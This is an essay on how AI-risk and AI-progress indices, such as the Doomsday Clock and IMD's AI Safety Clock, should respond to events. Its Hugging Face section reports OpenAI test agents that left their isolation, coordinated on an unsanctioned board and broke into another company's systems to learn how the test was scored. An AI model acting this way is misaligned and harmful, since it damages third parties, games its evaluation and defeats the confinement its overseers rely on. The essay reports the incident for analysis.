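The yearly schedule is much newer than the clock. The board used to move the hands quietly every few years, until Kennette Benedict, who ran the Bulletin before Bronson, decided to use what she called a "communications instrument" more. More than 2,000 media outlets covered the January 2015 announcement, according to the University of Chicago. The board now announces a setting every January, even when it leaves the hands where they were, as it did in 2016. A yearly press conference probably gives the board a mild incentive to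 move the hands, since an unchanged setting is less newsworthy.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, the clock didn't move. Too little was known at the time about the standoff or how it would end, according to Middle East Transparent. Bronson says in The Brussels Times' *'Real and palpable fear'* that the Bulletin's editor spent part of the crisis on a plane, writing an introduction to the next issue without knowing whether there would be anywhere left to land. By the time the Bulletin met to discuss the clock, fear had driven both governments to negotiate. They set up a direct line of communication and, in 1963, signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The Bulletin then moved the clock back, from seven minutes before midnight to twelve.

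The most dangerous days of the Cold War therefore appear in the clock's record only as an improvement. This would be a serious error if the clock measured daily danger, because the hands should have moved forward in October and back soon afterwards. But waiting was reasonable if the clock measures the outlook over several years, which had improved by 1963.

The board's move from 89 seconds to 85 on 27 January 2026 raises a different problem, because the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists gave many reasons for it but didn't divide the four seconds among them. The reasons included more aggressive behaviour by Russia, China and the United States, the approaching end of the last major treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, and record levels of carbon dioxide. On AI, the Bulletin cited military use, disinformation, the possible design of new pathogens, and the American government's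 cancellation of an order on AI safety.

All of this together moved the clock four seconds in 2026, whereas the Soviet test of 1949 had moved it four minutes. The board has little room left before midnight, and when it moved the clock one second in 2025, it told readers to treat even that as a sign of extreme danger. Because a second no longer means what it did in 1949, the size of a move can't be compared across the clock's history.

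### The IMD AI Safety Clock

IMD's clock has a shorter history and has only ever moved forward:

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Move | Main reasons IMD gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | First setting | Rapid progress in language models; first experiments with agents; little effect on the physical world |
| December 2024 | 26 | 3 | Better reasoning by agents; Chinese models; lack of unified regulation; AI companies' ties with defence |
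| February 2025 | 24 | 2 | Cheap open-source models such as DeepSeek's; more agents; huge investments; American deregulation; companies putting products before safety |
| September 2025 | 20 | 4 | GPT-5 and other new models; agents across whole companies; weapons; humanoid robots; AI in critical infrastructure |
| March 2026 | 18 | 2 | Four major models in 25 days; agents in everyday business software; robots and weapons; a wider gap between European and American regulation |

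Searches in early October 2026 found no later move. IMD says it assesses AI's *sophistication* (how well it reasons), *autonomy* (how far it acts without people) and *execution* (how far it can affect the physical world). It also lists the subjects it follows, from chips to robotics, and says it counts companies' voluntary safety policies differently from laws. But the dashboard is proprietary, and without a conversion rule no outsider could have worked out that the events of early 2025 were worth two minutes and those of the following months were worth four.

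The published reasons also suggest that IMD counted one development twice. In September 2025, IMD wrote that AI agents had crossed "from experimentation to mainstream deployment". Six months later, it used the same words to describe the defining shift since October. Agents had spread further by then, into Windows and Gmail for example, but a publisher has to subtract what the previous setting already included, and the announcements don't show that IMD did.

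It is equally hard to see what would move the clock back. Michael Wade, who directs the IMD centre responsible for the clock, says that effective regulation could slow or even reverse it. By March 2026 the European Union had begun to enforce its AI Act, with fines of up to 7 per cent of a company's global revenue. IMD mentioned this enforcement as one side of a growing divide with the United States, and readers can't tell whether the clock would have stood at 17 without the enforcement.

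### Are the clocks warnings or measurements?

*The Doomsday Clock is a myth machine* argues that the Bulletin's settings have followed elite anxieties at least as closely as any calculated danger. The hands moved away from midnight in the 1960s despite several near-misses, and towards it in the early 1980s in response to Ronald Reagan's rhetoric, although his strategy arguably helped to end the Cold War. It also criticises the Bulletin for counting AI as a danger but giving little weight to how AI could reduce danger, for example by balancing electricity grids that run on clean power.

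The makers usually reply that they are issuing a warning. The Bulletin has always said it wants to spur action, not spread fear, according to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026). Wade said much the same at the launch of his clock, which IMD designed "to raise awareness, not alarm".

This is a good defence of the Doomsday Clock, as long as nobody cites the Clock's setting as evidence of how dangerous the world is. It works less well for IMD, which contrasts its "more rigorous approach" with the speculative opinions of famous individuals. A publisher that claims rigour should be able to explain why an event moved its clock two minutes instead of one. The Bulletin's critics sometimes judge the danger of the early 1980s by how the period ended. A peaceful outcome doesn't prove that the danger was low, because a person facing a 20 per cent risk of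 death survives four times out of five.

### If the index is a probability

How far an event should move an index depends on what the number means. Suppose it is the probability of a major AI accident by 2035. If the panel knows today that it will answer 0.4 next month, it should answer 0.4 now, because it already has the reasons to. The panel may still expect its estimate to change a lot, but the possible increases and decreases, weighted by their likelihood, should balance.

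The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derived a further test from this idea. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares, and they measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. For anyone who responds correctly to evidence:

expected Σ (change in p)² = expected fall in p(1 − p)

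Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of the accident at 0.2 and is waiting for a safety report. She thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that it will be bad, which would raise her probability to 0.5, and a 75 per cent chance that it will be good, which would lower it to 0.1:

| Report | Chance | New probability | Squared change | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 25% | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
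| Good | 75% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Average | | 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

On average, her probability stays at 0.2, her squared movement is 0.03, and her uncertainty falls by 0.03. The squared movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal only on average, because a bad report would leave her less certain than before.

The test can catch both overreaction and underreaction. A panel that moves from 0.5 to 0.7 and back five times has a total squared movement of 0.40 but ends as uncertain as it began. It has almost certainly overreacted to each piece of news, since the expected total squared movement from 0.5 to a final answer is only 0.25. A panel that moves from 0.5 to 0.9 in forty steps of 0.01 has a total squared movement of only 0.004, although its uncertainty has fallen by 0.16. Its members were probably too slow to accept what the evidence already showed, and anyone watching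 could have predicted the next step.

Luck can produce either pattern in a single series, so Augenblick and Rabin's test needs many series to be convincing, and most AI indices have only one. Metaculus could apply the test to the eight component forecasts of the AGI Readiness Index, all of which should have answers by 2030. But one event can move several of those forecasts together, so they would count as fewer than eight separate tests.

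On this reading, a clock that only moves forward looks suspicious. If forward and backward moves were equally likely, IMD's four moves would all go the same way one time in eight, so their agreement is weak evidence. The Doomsday Clock has a longer record. Its hands moved forward seven times and back seven times up to 1991, and since then they have moved forward twelve times and back once, in 2010. Thirteen coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about once in 300 attempts.

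A sound probability estimate can rise often and fall rarely, provided the falls are large enough. For example, the estimated risk of war might creep up through years of small disputes and drop sharply when the rivals sign a treaty. The Doomsday Clock fitted this pattern in 1991, when it moved back seven minutes at once. It hasn't fitted the pattern since, because its twelve forward moves total more than sixteen minutes and its only backward move was one minute. If the clock is read as a probability, these moves suggest that the board has repeatedly been surprised in the same direction and hasn't learned to expect it. The Bulletin calls the clock a metaphor, so this criticism applies more to people who treat it as a probability than to the Bulletin.

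### If the index is a distance

An index of distance covered should mostly rise, because AI systems rarely lose abilities. A panel that puts today's AI at 0.50 can expect to put next year's at 0.60 without contradicting itself. The index can still fall if the panel decides that it overestimated AI or underestimated what superintelligence requires.

But a rise doesn't justify a jump of any size. Suppose a panel's best estimate is 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.10 to express its own uncertainty. A new system then appears whose performance, taken alone, would suggest 0.70. Demonstrations can mislead, so the panel gives that figure a standard deviation of 0.20. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and follow bell curves, the best way to combine them is:

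weight = old variance / (old variance + event's variance)

new reading = old reading + weight × (event's value − old reading)

The weight is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, so the new reading is 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.54. The panel's standard deviation also falls slightly, to 0.09. Different assumptions about the reliability of the event change the answer considerably:

| Standard deviation of the event's 0.70 | Weight | New reading |
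|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.51 |

Nobody knows these standard deviations precisely, so panelists should use the calculation to check their scores, not to set them. If the panel moved from 0.50 to 0.65, for example, the weight would have to be 0.75, which implies a standard deviation under 0.06 for the event. The panel would be treating one demonstration as better evidence than everything it knew before. That may be justified for some demonstrations, but the panel should be able to explain why.

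Without the panelists' own ranges, a publisher can't tell whether a rise of 0.04 is timid or excessive.

### What makes an event informative

An event is informative if it would have been unlikely had AI been less advanced. A company's claim that its new model is the best yet is weak evidence, because companies say this about most new models. If an outside team gets the model to finish a month of unfamiliar work, that is much stronger evidence, because weaker systems would probably fail.

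Repeated coverage of an event adds less evidence than it seems to. If two independent tests each suggested 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.20, the reading in the example would rise to about 0.57. Two newspaper articles about the same test should leave it at 0.54. Panelists who read about an event ten times in a week may feel that they have ten reasons to raise their scores.

An event also usually bears on only one or two domains. If the index is the arithmetic mean of five equally weighted domain scores, raising one score by 0.10 raises the index by 0.02. A panelist impressed by a mathematical proof who raises all five scores by 0.10 makes the proof's effect on the index five times as large.

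Evidence that the panel already expected should move its view very little. Suppose that in July the panel stands at 0.50 and, knowing that several companies will release models in the autumn, predicts 0.53 for October. The releases then suggest 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the panel's prediction still has a standard deviation of 0.10, the new evidence gets a weight of 0.2, and the new reading is 0.53 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.534. The panel had already predicted 0.030 of the 0.034 rise since July, although readers will credit the rise to the new models.

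A publisher can apply a version of the movement test to a distance index by asking panelists in every wave to predict the next reading. The index may rise every time, but the errors in these predictions should balance out over the years. If the panel keeps predicting a quarterly rise of 0.02 and the index keeps rising by 0.05, the panel is underestimating the speed of progress and should expect larger rises.

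### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra received scores of 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported both scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The scores differ because of the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and manages the information it works with. ARC Prize obtained the lower score with a standard harness that doesn't depend on which company built the model. The harness for the higher score used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

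The scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent both bear mainly on reasoning. A panel should first check which set-up produced the earlier scores used for comparison. ARC Prize treats 62.7 per cent as the like-for-like figure, so the panel should use it to measure progress since the last wave. Using 99.9 per cent would credit the model with an improvement that came partly from the software around it.

A panelist could also argue for the higher score, because Caruso asks about the most advanced AI anywhere and people can use a model together with good supporting software. This argument is strong only if OpenAI's features help with long tasks in general, rather than mostly with puzzles of this kind. After checking how well the features work elsewhere, a panelist could reasonably use the lower score to judge the change and the higher one to judge the current level. Counting the two scores as separate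 successes would be a mistake, because they come from the same model on the same benchmark. A score of 99.9 per cent also doesn't mean that AI is almost at the end of the scale, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) on 26 August. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

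For a distance index, the attack is relevant to the autonomy score. The panel should first ask how much of it reflected a new ability and how much a failure of confinement. If earlier agents could have done the same with the same access, the event is evidence of a weakness in OpenAI's precautions but little evidence of progress. If they would have lost track of the task or failed to coordinate, autonomy deserves a higher score. The failure of confinement belongs in Caruso's governance overlay, outside the headline number.

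An index of risk should respond differently, because weak precautions are part of what it measures. It may also have to move twice, first for the event and then for the response to it. OpenAI afterwards paused some of its training for two weeks and announced changes to its safety rules, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). As with the Cuban crisis, a frightening event can leave people better protected than before, although a two-week pause is far weaker evidence of that than a treaty.

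The attack also shows the drawback of reacting quickly. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A panel that voted on 17 July would have scored the attack without knowing that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and one that voted before METR's report would have known much less about how the agents had worked together.

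IMD had described something similar in March, when it wrote that the clock's next move would probably depend less on another powerful model than on whether AI crossed certain thresholds, such as coordination between AI systems. Yet the clock still stood at 18 minutes on 5 September, ten days after METR's findings. Without a precise threshold, outsiders can't tell whether IMD judged that the attack fell short or was waiting for its next assessment.

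### A report with redactions

As of early October 2026, METR's report on the pace of development at Anthropic was due in November. It is relevant to recursive improvement, since a central question is how much AI is speeding up AI development. It is also relevant to Caruso's capability trajectory domain, so a panelist could easily count the same finding twice.

Because the report will contain redactions, the panel should first ask who chose them and by what rule. Removing all details of a certain kind, such as the size of Anthropic's computing clusters, leaves gaps but doesn't favour either conclusion, whereas removing figures after seeing whether they are high or low does. Suppose five measures put the speed-up from AI at 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.7 times, an average of 1.7. Removing the highest, which might worry regulators, lowers the average to 1.45, while removing the lowest, which might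 disappoint investors, raises it to 1.85. Readers who see only four figures can't tell whether the highest or the lowest was removed.

If METR has seen everything, it could largely solve this by stating whether the missing material would change its conclusions. If it can't, panelists should give the report a larger standard deviation and move their scores less. Panelists can also prepare for the report, which they couldn't do for the attack. Each panelist could write down in October what she expects METR to find, so that in November only the difference between the report and her expectation affects her score.

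### Fixed waves, continuous revision and off-cycle updates

The Singularity Index collects scores in fixed waves. Q16 PBC plans one each quarter and set aside all of October for the first, so a report published in November would not affect the scores until the next wave, probably in January. This delay is the main drawback of a fixed schedule, and it matters more in AI than in most fields.

In return, every reading covers a similar period, panelists know when they have to work, and facts have time to emerge. The publisher also can't time a reading to make the index look as dramatic as possible, which protects the credibility of a company that sells subscriptions. However, a month is a long time to keep a questionnaire open. If a major model appeared on 15 October, experts who answered on the 3rd and those who answered on the 28th would be judging different systems, and the spread in their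 answers would look like disagreement. Q16 PBC could avoid this by telling everyone to ignore evidence from after 30 September.

With continuous revision, people can change their answers whenever they like, and the publisher recalculates the index each time. Metaculus does this for the AGI Readiness Index. The index can respond to an event within hours, and the full history of changes is well suited to testing whether forecasters overreact. Continuous revision suits a website with many participants. On a ten-person panel, some answers would be months old at any time, and an unchanged index could mean either that nothing important had happened or that nobody had logged in. Outsiders could also match a sudden change to a panelist who had just written about the event, which would weaken that panelist's anonymity.

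An *off-cycle update* is an extra change between waves in response to an event. IMD keeps this option open, but leaves itself to decide which developments justify a change. A stated trigger would remove most of that discretion. For example, a publisher could announce the following rule before its first wave:

- After a major event, it waits 14 days and asks every panelist whether any of her domain scores has changed by at least 0.05 in either direction.
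- If at least half say yes, the whole panel rescores the affected domains.
- The publisher reports the result even if the index hasn't moved.

It matters that updates can move the index in either direction. Suppose a year brings two events that each justify a rise of 0.04 and two discoveries that each justify a fall of 0.04, such as finding that a famous model had seen the test answers in advance. If the publisher updates the index only for the rises, it could be 0.08 too high until the next full wave. Discoveries that lower the estimate tend to attract less attention, so the publisher would have to look for them deliberately.

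For a small volunteer panel, quarterly waves with a rarely used trigger for extra rounds seem the best compromise. Of the three events, only the attack on Hugging Face would have been a strong reason for an extra round, and only after METR had reported. By then the October wave was five weeks away, so waiting for it would have done little harm.

### When the panel changes instead of its opinion

One event may justify moving the index by only a few hundredths, and changes in the panel's membership can move it by much more. Joseph Engelberg, Charles Manski and Jared Williams (2011) described this problem in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts by a Panel of Changing Composition*, using the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Economists routinely treated changes in the survey's average as changes in forecasters' expectations, although different people had answered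 in different quarters.

Turnover is particularly misleading when the event itself causes it. Take the ten scores from earlier, which had a median of 0.475. After a spectacular model release, the experts at 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 lose interest in the panel and don't reply. Three newcomers, who applied because the release impressed them, score 0.65, 0.75 and 0.80. The other seven change nothing:

| | Before the release | After the release |
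|---|---|---|
| Median of everyone who answered | 0.475 | 0.625 |
| Median of the seven who answered both times | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The published index would rise by 0.15, almost four times the rise in the worked example, even though nobody on the panel had changed their mind. Journalists would naturally attribute the rise to the new model.

Turnover can also hide a real response. Suppose laboratories hire the two experts who scored 0.70 and 0.95, and they must leave the panel because Q16 PBC excludes laboratory employees. The remaining eight each raise their scores by 0.04, and two newcomers score 0.45 and 0.48. The median falls from 0.475 to 0.465, although everyone who stayed thinks AI has advanced. This could happen repeatedly if laboratories prefer to hire people who believe in rapid progress.

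Comparing only the people who answered both waves exposes both errors, but on a small panel it can also reveal a departing member's score. It also can't show how the people who left would have answered. In the first example, if each of the three missing experts could have moved by up to 0.20 in either direction, the average change for the original ten could be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.06. That range includes both no response and the 0.04 that a well-judged response might have produced.

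## Whether expert panels have judged AI progress correctly

An index can be wrong even if its publisher keeps the panel stable and pools the scores sensibly, because the experts may be wrong about AI. Psychologists who design tests and researchers who rate countries have four standard checks for this kind of error.

### Four tests for an index

*Agreement between raters* is the degree to which experts who judge the same things give them similar scores. A common measure is the intraclass correlation, which for the mean of n experts is roughly:

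agreement = variance between objects / (variance between objects + error variance / n)

Suppose a panel scores a dozen AI models whose true levels have a standard deviation of 0.2, and a typical expert's error is also 0.2. The reliability of one expert's scores, meaning the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the models, is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.5. The reliability of the mean of ten experts' scores is 0.91 if their errors are independent. This calculation requires scores for several systems, so the publisher of an index that rates only AI as a whole can report how much the experts' scores differ but not whether the experts can tell a stronger system from a weaker one. Even when experts agree closely, they may all be making the same mistake.

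*Stability* means that the same experts give the same score again when nothing has changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), gave a rough idea of how much answers drift when it repeated a question after nine months. The question was about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale that goes up to 10. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74 per cent stayed within one point of their first answer, 15 per cent rose by more than a point and 11 per cent fell by more than a point. AI advanced quickly between the two surveys, so this wasn't a pure test of stability. But some of the movement is probably noise, since one person in nine gave a clearly lower answer despite that progress.

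*Agreement with independent measures* compares the panel's scores with figures from other sources, such as test results. *Prediction of later outcomes* checks whether the scores predict something observable. For example, if a panel raises its autonomy score, businesses should soon be giving AI longer tasks.

The publishers of AI indices have released very little of this evidence. The OECD's account of how it validated its indicators describes the review by 25 researchers but gives no figure for agreement between raters. The OECD planned to start a monthly expert survey in 2026, modelled on a University of Chicago panel of economists, and that survey could supply such a figure. Caruso has promised to publish the spread of scores, which would be a first step toward measuring agreement. IMD doesn't say how many experts it consults, so outsiders can't begin to assess whether they agree. Metaculus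 has the best prospect of passing the prediction test, because the questions in its AGI Readiness Index should have answers by 2030. None of these publishers appears to have reported a stability test or a systematic comparison with an independent measure. The best evidence about the judges therefore comes from panels that make forecasts.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were *superforecasters*, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly about world politics. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively, because the organisers also wanted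 to know whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened on four AI questions:

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
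| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress, but the experts gave the four actual outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four outcomes reflect the unexpectedly fast improvement of language models, so together they are closer to one piece of evidence in the experts' favor than to four.

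Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but their forecasts were closer only in AI. Specialists may simply be optimistic about their own subject, and that optimism may just have happened to be closer in AI. On the climate questions, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the real price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

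Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The median of many forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation, which supports pooling. But individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, and there was no evidence that the median did either. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, which favours simple rules.

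Participants' short-term accuracy was also almost unrelated to their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A risk index's publisher therefore can't find the right long-term view by picking the people who did best on the short-term questions.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP began in June 2025, and its members answer new questions every month. The 339 experts at its launch included highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. For most quantities, respondents give low, middle and high estimates and explain their reasoning in writing. In the early waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

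Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. They found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists.

Three of the panel's forecasts already have informative outcomes. They concern LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems; FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that could take a doctoral student days; and METR's 80 per cent time horizon, which is roughly the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes four times out of five.

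| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems | Experts in late 2025: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey |
| METR's 80% time horizon | For the end of 2026, asked in April and May: experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| FrontierMath | In 2025, for 2030: experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |

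AI has reached a level in programming that the experts had not expected until 2030, but the result is less dramatic than it looks because the test was small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. A reader pointed out in a comment on the post that this set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two more than their combined total.

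The time-horizon forecast was for the end of the year, but the best model was already close to it by May. The baseline at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. One more doubling from the May level, which would take about four months on METR's earlier trend, would exceed six hours, well above every group's median. Superforecasters had lagged behind experts in 2022 but did not here. Their median forecast for when a model would manage eight-hour tasks at the same success rate was 2028, while the experts' was 2030.

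The FrontierMath outcome comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which compares 18 months of forecasts with events up to October. Todd adds that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. He thinks superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Events the company heads had predicted within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

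This is awkward for Caruso, who set up a panel partly because he distrusts company heads. A financial interest can bias a forecast toward what turns out to be right. But Todd's comparison is informal. He chose which forecasts to include, he sits on LEAP himself, and some of his figures should be treated with caution. He puts the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 at 53 per cent, while the institute gives 33. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. The panels seem to have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, but they seem to have been about right on its economic effect.

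### Why a poor forecaster may be a good judge

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he guessed halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also misread how benchmark scores rise. They tend to follow an S-shaped curve. If the odds of solving a typical problem double in a given time, a score of 2 per cent rises to about 4, 10 rises to 18, and 50 rises to 67. A forecaster who sees a score rise from 2 to 4 per cent and then predicts two more points a year will soon be far too low.

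Neither mistake is about present systems. In April 2026 anyone could look up the 80 per cent time horizon, which was 1.5 hours. If the forecasters who expected 3.4 hours by December were wrong, they misjudged how quickly it would double.

The forecasting record is still somewhat relevant to an index. Someone who thinks language models only imitate understanding will probably rate them low today and expect slow progress, so a panel full of people who expect slow progress may include some harsh raters. One of the Singularity Index's five domains, capability trajectory, also seems to be largely about speed, which experts have misjudged.

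Testing whether experts can rate present AI capability requires comparing their ratings with existing facts that they don't know. The OECD's exercise with the adult skills test came close, because anyone could give the same questions to a machine. In LEAP's main question about AGI, panelists estimate the chance that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. This is a sensible way to resolve a forecast about a vague term, but it makes the panel's opinion correct by definition, so it can't be used to show that the panel has misjudged AI.

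### Two independent measures

Two existing measures could serve for comparison. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Indices of this kind, which link models through the benchmarks they share, usually rest on item response theory, which psychologists developed for comparing pupils who sat different exams. In its simplest form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.2:

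| Model's capability | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 | 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

The benchmark separates models at 140 and 150 easily, but models at 170 and 180 get almost the same score. If the answer key has mistakes, even that small difference may disappear. So although the index has no upper limit, it depends on a supply of benchmarks hard enough for the newest models. Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra (2026) put that model at 167 in September 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5 a year earlier.

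The index can also include only what someone has made into a benchmark. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied partly on a similar index. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the assessment warned that that index covers easily verified tasks and may overstate real gains.

METR's time horizon measures AI progress in human working time, a unit that people can picture. METR times skilled humans on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to how long the humans needed. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of writing custom graphics-chip code for a trading program while keeping all of its functions, which takes programmers about eight hours. GPT-2, from 2019, could only manage tasks that take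 people about two seconds, while GPT-5 could manage tasks that take people around three hours, though the models themselves may take much less time.

The curve has roughly this form, where t is the task's length, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent time horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes (see the table of forecasts). If the 50 per cent horizon were exactly 16 hours, b would be about 0.84, and extrapolating the same curve would give a 99 per cent horizon of about four minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon because that would require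 many more very short tasks, and a single faulty task could distort the result.

The measure also has a ceiling, as METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May. Lower estimates still depend on which tasks are in the set. When METR (2026) enlarged its set in January, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although the models hadn't changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The measure used to check the panel therefore also has problems by the standard of the stability test.

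METR has since raised the upper limit of its measurements. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

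### A blind test with past models

A publisher could compare its panel with both measures in one exercise. It would choose perhaps ten models released over about two years, remove their names and dates, and give panelists recordings of each one doing the same jobs. The panelists would score every model in each domain on the index's normal scale, without seeing any benchmark results. One model would appear twice under different labels.

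This exercise would cover three of the four tests. With ten models to rate, the publisher could calculate agreement between raters. The repeated model would test stability, at least within one sitting. The panel's ranking could then go beside the rankings from Epoch and METR, with a rank correlation to summarise the match:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For instance, if Epoch ranks six models 1 to 6 and the panel gives the same models the ranks 1, 3, 2, 4, 6 and 5, the sum of d² is 4 and the correlation is 0.89.

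A high correlation would be easy to get if the models differed widely in ability, because it takes no expertise to see that GPT-5 is better than GPT-2. Most of the models should therefore be close in ability. Panelists may also recognise a model from its style, so the publisher can ask them to guess each model's name and then repeat the analysis without the cases where they guessed correctly.

A panel that always agrees with the benchmarks may add nothing to them, so the publisher also needs results that neither the panel nor the benchmark makers have seen. These could come from 200 new jobs from real businesses, with the clients judging whether the work was good enough to use. If the panel ranks a model below its benchmark results and the model then does badly on the jobs, the experts have noticed something the benchmarks missed. If the model does well, the experts' adjustment has made the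 index worse.

The exercise would be a lot of work for volunteers, but the publisher would only need to run it once every year or two. It could show that experts can tell better systems from worse ones, but not that 0.6 is the right share of the distance to superintelligence.

### Are experts redundant where benchmarks exist?

The case against using a panel is fairly strong in a domain with good tests. Outsiders can't repeat a panel the way they can repeat a benchmark. Experts also get much of their information from the same benchmarks, so asking them adds opinion and error to numbers the publisher could have used directly. The 2022 tournament is also discouraging, because its pooled forecasts didn't beat a line drawn through past data.

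One reply is that tests can lose their usefulness or turn out to be faulty, while an expert can at least discount a benchmark that she knows to be faulty. FrontierMath lost most of its ability to separate top models within about a year of LEAP's first forecasts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) also describes a revision that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all the problems, so a forecast from 2025 and a score from September 2026 may not refer to quite the same test.

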